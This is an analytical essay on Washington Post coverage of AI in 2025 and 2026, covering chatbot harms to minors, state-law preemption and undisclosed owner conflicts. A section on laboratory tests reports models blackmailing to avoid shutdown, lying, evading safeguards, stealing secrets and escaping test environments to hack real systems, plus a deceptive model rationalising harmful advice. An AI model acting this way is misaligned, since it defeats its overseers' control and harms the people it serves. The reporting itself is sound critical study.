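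These disclosures covered the newspaper's contract but not its owner's investments. Neither the June story nor the September one on Juliana mentioned that Amazon had invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google. The critical reporting on OpenAI suggests that the partnership did not stop the newsroom from criticizing the company. That reporting is a poor test of independence from Bezos, who had no obvious reason to object to bad news about Amazon's competitors.

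### The Character.AI chats of an 11-year-old

In December the Post reported on R, a girl whose mother, H, found dozens of AI conversations on R's phone. The Post used only their middle initials. The version syndicated in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why*, relies mainly on H's account. Reporters also reviewed screenshots of the chats and H's emails with a legal representative of Character.AI, and interviewed psychologists and a police investigator.

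R began using the app in June 2024, when she was 11, sending messages such as "What's up? I'm bored." Over about two months, some of the chats became sexual and threatening. When R refused the advances of a character named "Mafia Husband", it replied, "You don't have a choice here." After some graphic messages, the app displayed a notice that the AI sometimes generated replies that broke the company's guidelines. R also acted out a suicide with another character. Outside the app, she was crying at night and having panic attacks.

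H assumed an adult was grooming her daughter and went to the police. A detective explained that software had written the messages and the police could do nothing because "there's not a real person on the other end". Kevin Roughton, who commands a North Carolina task force on internet crimes against children, confirmed to the Post that the criminal law on child exploitation is written for cases with an identifiable human offender. This gap is directly relevant to the moratorium, because a state would have to pass a new law about AI to close it.

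The screenshots are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote to a child, but weaker evidence that the chats caused R's decline, since she was also using TikTok and Snapchat without permission. Her anxiety eased over the following months, while she was in therapy and spending more time with friends.

Character.AI would not comment on possible litigation. It told the Post that on 24 November 2025 it had begun blocking users under 18 from chatting with its characters, which it called "an extraordinary step". H planned to file a complaint through the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represented Garcia and Juliana's parents. The firm's clients gave the Post access to private chats that outsiders rarely see, but the firm chooses clients who have a case to bring. This story also included the note about OpenAI, whose chatbot it mentioned only in passing.

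### The analysis of Adam Raine's account

On 22 December, a guest column in the Post's opinion section warned about chatbots and vulnerable people. On 27 December, the Post published *What ChatGPT said to a suicidal teen*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025). They alleged that the company gave ChatGPT to minors even though it knew the chatbot could encourage dependency and suicidal thoughts.

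At the Post's request, the family's lawyers in that lawsuit shared an analysis of Adam's account, which let reporters chart how his use of ChatGPT changed over time (Post, quoted in Currier, 2025). He started using it for homework in late 2024, and by early 2025 he was spending several hours a day talking to it about his anxiety and distress. The lawyers counted 74 alerts between December and April that urged him to contact a suicide hotline. They also counted 243 times that ChatGPT mentioned one suicide method, many more than Adam did, according to Storyboard18.

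The public could not check these counts because, PolitiFact reported, the full transcripts were under seal. OpenAI objected that the family had quoted from them selectively. A reply that named the method while urging Adam not to use it would add to the 243 just as a reply that helped him would. The counts show that the subject came up often, but not whether ChatGPT was discouraging Adam or helping him each time.

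OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had shown signs of depression before he used ChatGPT and had violated its terms of service by getting around its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and had repeatedly encouraged him to turn to people he trusted. OpenAI's total could be consistent with the lawyers' count of 74 if it included other kinds of referral or covered a longer period.

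OpenAI's defense does not fully answer the family's complaint, because the alerts also suggest that the software repeatedly detected that the boy was in danger and continued the conversation. The family alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, according to the newsletter AI Human Story. Experts told the Post that automatic hotline referrals may not be enough for someone in severe distress.

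The Post counted six lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, none of which had reached trial by the end of 2025. AI Human Story reported that at least 13 suits over psychological harm or death have since been joined in one California proceeding. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that another mother sued in 2026. OpenAI had added parental controls and alerts, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October 2026 that the alerts had not worked.

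### Laboratory tests and catastrophic risk

Research on larger AI dangers, such as loss of human control, relies on different evidence. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which it placed leading models in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down or having their goals blocked, and had few ways out. In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that models from several companies often resorted to blackmail. Some also lied, evaded safeguards or tried to steal company secrets.

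Nobody was hurt in these tests, and the 96% rate came from a scenario designed to leave the model few other options, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in normal use. Researchers can, however, control the conditions of a test and repeat it. The chatbot investigations document real people and real messages, but reporters depend on what families, lawyers and users release, and cannot isolate what the chatbot caused.

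The Post's June story combined the two kinds of evidence. It drew on a laboratory test of a deceptive model, which Williams and colleagues presented partly to show how a model's behavior can go wrong without anyone intending it. When they let the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it usually justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. That result concerns the control of AI systems in general, but the Post presented it as a consumer story, which made it easier to understand but left out most of its implications for more capable models.

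Two later Post stories were directly about catastrophic risk. In April 2026 the paper examined the people who warn of AI catastrophe and the donors who fund them, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. It is fair for political reporters to examine who funds these warnings, but the funding does not determine whether the warnings are right.

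The August 2026 story reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of controlled test environments and tried to hack real systems, according to CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A group of 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI that the hacking may have been illegal and told it to keep its records of the incidents, according to the syndicated text in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both stories included the note about the Post's partnership with OpenAI.

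## The return of the state-law fight and the opinion pages' answer, August to December 2025

The 99–1 vote in July left states free to enforce their AI laws, and by August some of the technology industry's richest backers were preparing to influence who would write the next ones. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) covered Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna Brockman; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had endorsed Trump in 2024 and had ties to his AI advisers.

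Leading the Future planned to support "pro-AI" candidates in the 2026 congressional elections and to oppose those it expected to slow AI development. It modeled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC whose coalition spent more than $130 million on the 2024 races to win favorable rules for cryptocurrency. According to the Post, Fairshake's money helped defeat two popular Democrats, Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown. More than a year before the midterms, Leading the Future had about three quarters as much money as Fairshake's coalition had spent. A committee with that much money can influence lawmakers even without spending in their races, because they have seen Porter and Brown lose.

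The Post also described the committee as an attempt to end an argument within the technology industry about whether AI could overpower humanity. Many of the "doomers" in this argument had ties to effective altruism, a movement that had largely turned to the dangers of very advanced AI. Their opponents, the "boomers", wanted no restrictions and often cited competition with China. These labels fit the state-law fight badly. Most of the state laws that Congress had tried to suspend dealt with harms such as discrimination and fake images, and a legislator could vote for them without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Leading the Future's money threatened both the critics worried about extinction and those worried about these other harms. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the group was opposing state AI regulation by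 November, and Meta had followed with political committees of its own.

### The Republican split over AI

In November Trump again urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, if necessary by attaching the measure to a defense bill. The White House also floated an executive order that would have the Justice Department sue states over those laws. The Post's story on the reaction, which ran in the suburban Chicago paper Daily Herald as *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*, reported opposition at every level of Trump's party, including from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the governors of Florida, Arkansas and Utah.

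These Republicans worried about jobs, children and electricity bills. Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, thought the country had already made a mistake by letting social media companies harm children's mental health. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who had helped ban the use of AI to create sexual content featuring children, said preemption would "obliterate the important work we've done". Ron DeSantis of Florida defended regulation in the name of personal liberty, one of Bezos's two pillars. He compared preemption to mask mandates during the coronavirus pandemic and warned that "your freedom can also be undermined by these massive companies".

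The Post gave some of the evidence on the other side, citing a Yale study that found no discernible sign that AI was disrupting the labor market. It also reported that industry leaders expected thousands of new jobs and breakthroughs in medicine. The story is better evidence of Republican officials' views than of Republican voters' views. It cited a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, but that figure covers adults of all parties and doesn't measure views on preemption. The claim that Trump's supporters were "not for this" came from Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

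Trump signed the order on Thursday 11 December. The following Sunday the Post published an account of how he came to sign it, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, including White House officials. According to The New Republic's *MAGA and Silicon Valley Are Battling for Influence in the White House*, the Post reported that conservative groups, members of Congress and governors had contacted the White House to object to a leaked draft. Officials then changed the draft to win over Republicans and quiet critics. One of the Post's sources still felt that Trump had traded millions of votes across the country for thousands in rich regions that Republicans would never win.

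The main changes in the signed version, according to The Spokesman-Review, were exemptions for state laws on children's safety, data centers and a state's own purchase and use of AI. But the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies those exemptions only to the law that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress, as Arroyo (2025) also explains in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. Congress might never pass that law, and nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. On lawsuits, the critics won only a promise from the White House that it would not go after state laws protecting children and consumers, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*.

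### What the December order directs

The first of the December order's three main parts is litigation. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

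Under the second part, states on the Commerce Department's list would lose access, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to some of the funds remaining in BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June. This threat was smaller than Cruz's because it covered only "non-deployment" funds, which do not pay for building internet connections. Agencies were also to review their other discretionary grants. Where the law allowed, they could require a state either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign an agreement not to enforce any it already had while it received the money.

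Third, two of Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump also asked two regulators to find grounds for preemption in their existing powers. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national standard for what AI developers must disclose, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law.

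The request to the FTC relies on an unusual argument. The order's example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law it names. Suppose a bank's model predicts that applicants from one group will default more often, and the bank adjusts the scores to avoid a discriminatory result. In the administration's view, the state has forced the model to give a false answer, which deceives the customer and so violates the federal ban on deception. This argument treats a prediction as a fact. But a credit score is an estimate from past data, which may reflect discrimination, and a bank that openly explains how it calculates its scores would not obviously be deceiving anyone.

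### Why lawyers doubted the order

In its news report on the signing, which the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2025) quoted, the Post said the plan would face considerable challenges in court because the Constitution gives states wide freedom to legislate where Congress has not. LawAI had made a similar point about the draft. A president generally cannot preempt state laws without Congress, and the draft did not claim otherwise.

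The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) examined the legal limits on the order's methods. An executive order gives the Justice Department no new right to sue, so each lawsuit needs a basis in a federal statute or the Constitution. Agencies cannot change grant terms set by Congress. The FTC's reading of its own statute would also carry less weight than it once did, because the Supreme Court has ended the doctrine requiring judges to defer to agencies' interpretations.

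The Brennan Center was less convincing when it said that virtually all state AI laws were probably on solid legal ground because the industry would already have challenged the weak ones. Many of these laws were new, and a company may tolerate a law that costs less than a lawsuit. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a suit against Colorado's law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or the sexes while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. It could have made this argument without any executive order, which bears out the Brennan Center's main point.

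An order with little legal force can still discourage a state that does not want to spend years in court. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* accepted that 50 sets of rules are difficult for national companies, but objected that the order put nothing in place of the state laws and left everyone in legal uncertainty.

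Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge in August 2026 to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nudes from photographs of people. Levy found in June that states kept passing AI laws while Congress stalled, although Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one and a Utah bill stopped moving after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence objection.

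### The opinion section in December

O'Neal had run the Post's opinion section for five months when Trump signed the order. That month the section published *AI regulation is properly a national issue*. Bloomberg's editorial writers also took up the subject in *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025), published on Bloomberg Law. On 4 December they asked whether it was wise to put 50 statehouses in charge of regulating AI, citing about $150 billion of private investment in the industry and a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. State lawmakers had introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024 and even more in 2025.

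Those figures do not clearly support the conclusion. The industry attracted its investment while the states were legislating, which suggests that state laws had not yet hurt it much. The number of bills also exaggerates the burden, because companies must obey only those that pass. The guest column the Post ran in May put the number enacted in 2024 at 107, about one for every six bills in Bloomberg's total.

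The Denver Gazette's *A presidential reprieve from Colorado's bungled AI law*, another editorial, welcomed the December order as a way out for a state that had struggled to make its own law work. It noted that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also wanted rules to come from Washington. The Gazette overstated the order's effect by describing Trump as blocking states from regulating AI. Bezos owns neither Bloomberg nor the Gazette, so editors could reach this position without his stake in Amazon, and an editorial in favor of national rules would not by itself be a sign of his influence.

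An editorial of 11 December, the day of the signing, is a better test of the Post's independence. It addressed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The Associated Press distributed the text, and iNFOnews reprinted it in its *Editorial Roundup*. The Post argued that Trump had his priorities backward. It said he had declared the trade deficit, which the country has run every year since 1976, an extraordinary threat to national security, but was now letting America's main adversary buy equipment that could help it catch up in AI.

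The Post argued in the editorial that chips matter so much because the United States leads in computing power, while China has advantages in electricity, engineers and its defense industry. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that if China got H200s, the American lead in AI computing power would shrink in 2026 from about tenfold to fivefold. Defenders of the sales replied that the Chinese military would not trust American chips. The Post answered that nobody can easily track a chip once it is in China, and cited Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in cyberattacks.

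The editorial made an exception for national security, arguing that even committed free traders would not sell missiles to an enemy, although Bezos's pillars might have led the Post to defend a company's right to sell its products abroad. It also suggested that Nvidia's chief executive had benefited from a good relationship with the president, and called Trump's planned 25% tax on the exports unconstitutional. Yglesias had proposed judging the new section by whether it attacked Trump's tariffs and the favors that companies sought from the White House. This editorial did both, on a matter central to Trump's AI policy. It warned of AI in the hands of a rival government but did not discuss whether the companies building the technology could control it.

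On 22 December the section published *'I've seen it all'* (2025), a guest column that called large language models "an immensely powerful social technology" and argued that companies were building products whose behavior would count as manipulative in a person. Flattery, possessiveness and jealousy are familiar ways of keeping someone in an abusive relationship. Many states can prosecute a therapist who leads a person toward suicide, and the writer asked whether the law might hold chatbots responsible too. AI companies were trying to reduce flattery themselves, but the writer thought the stakes were high enough for "political scrutiny as well".

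The column cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users had engaged in suicidal thinking on its platform. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people chatbots reach, but not how many they harmed, since people in distress may turn to ChatGPT as they would to a diary. The comparison with therapists is the stronger argument, because it shows a gap in the law that does not depend on any estimate. It also bears on the December order, whose exemption for child safety would not protect a state that extended its rules for therapists to chatbots used by adults.

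The writer called for political scrutiny of a profitable industry but did not say which level of government should act, so an editor who preferred national rules could still publish the column. The opinion section had run a defense of state AI laws in May under its interim editor, and under O'Neal it still published an outside writer who did not trust AI companies to correct themselves.

### Editorials that left out Bezos's interests

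NPR media correspondent Folkenflik (2025), in *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*, identified three editorials from the second half of October on matters in which Bezos or Amazon had an interest. None disclosed that interest when first published, and each took a position that suited the Post's owner.

The editorial closest to AI, on 18 October, urged officials in Washington, D.C., to approve self-driving cars faster and called safety "a phony excuse" for delay. Less than three weeks earlier, Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, had announced that the city would be its next market. An editorial on 15 October praised the military's plans for very small nuclear reactors. Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy to develop small reactors to power its data centers, and Bezos's private fund had invested in a Canadian nuclear fusion company. The third editorial, on 25 October,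 defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom, a project Amazon had donated to.

The conflict was most direct in the Zoox case, because faster approval could have brought Amazon customers in the city the editorial was about. The link to reactors is weaker, since that editorial was about a military program. Three examples cannot show how often the Post left out such interests, because nobody counted the editorials that disclosed them. In the ballroom editorial, the Post added a mention of Amazon's donation only after Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia, asked about the omission, and it did not tell readers that it had changed the text. Neither the Post nor O'Neal answered NPR's questions.

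Ruth Marcus, deputy editor of the editorial page before she resigned, told Folkenflik that in her time "we never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts. Folkenflik added that the Post's reporters still routinely disclosed them.

Paul Farhi, who had covered the media and other subjects in 35 years as a Post reporter, compared the two sides of the paper in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* in June 2026. He reviewed six months of the Post's commentary on data centers and could not find one editorial or column that opposed building them. Some pieces noted near the end that Bezos owned the Post, but many did not. An editorial of 8 June attacked politicians who opposed new data centers without mentioning that Amazon was then spending about $60 billion to build them in four states. A 50-minute podcast by the opinion section's editors and columnists also left out the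 connection. Farhi had trouble finding any mention of the Post's agreement with OpenAI, even in columns about ChatGPT.

The newsroom was more skeptical. Its reporters wrote about the electricity and water that data centers use, their noise and pollution, and the people who live near them. On 7 June, the day before the editorial, a front-page story described local opposition to an Amazon data center in a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, and disclosed Bezos's connection to the company. Farhi judged the newsroom's disclosures generally rigorous and consistent. However, in the Daily Herald version of the November story on Republicans, the Post noted its partnership with OpenAI but not its owner's connection to Amazon, whose chief executive the story cited on the future of jobs.

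Farhi's review covers 2026, so it cannot show how the opinion section treated data centers in 2025. It does show that omissions similar to those NPR found in October continued beyond the new editor's first months. O'Neal and his deputy did not respond to Farhi. Olivia Petersen, a Post spokesperson, declined to discuss particular articles but said the paper aims to make Bezos's ownership clear in editorials that mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way." She also noted that the Post's website states who owns the paper and includes its disclosure policy.

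Under that standard, a disclosure is needed only if the writer mentions Amazon, so an editorial can call for more data centers without disclosing anything, even though Amazon operates hundreds of them. Readers of such an editorial need the disclosure most, because nothing in the text would lead them to think of Amazon or look up the paper's owner.
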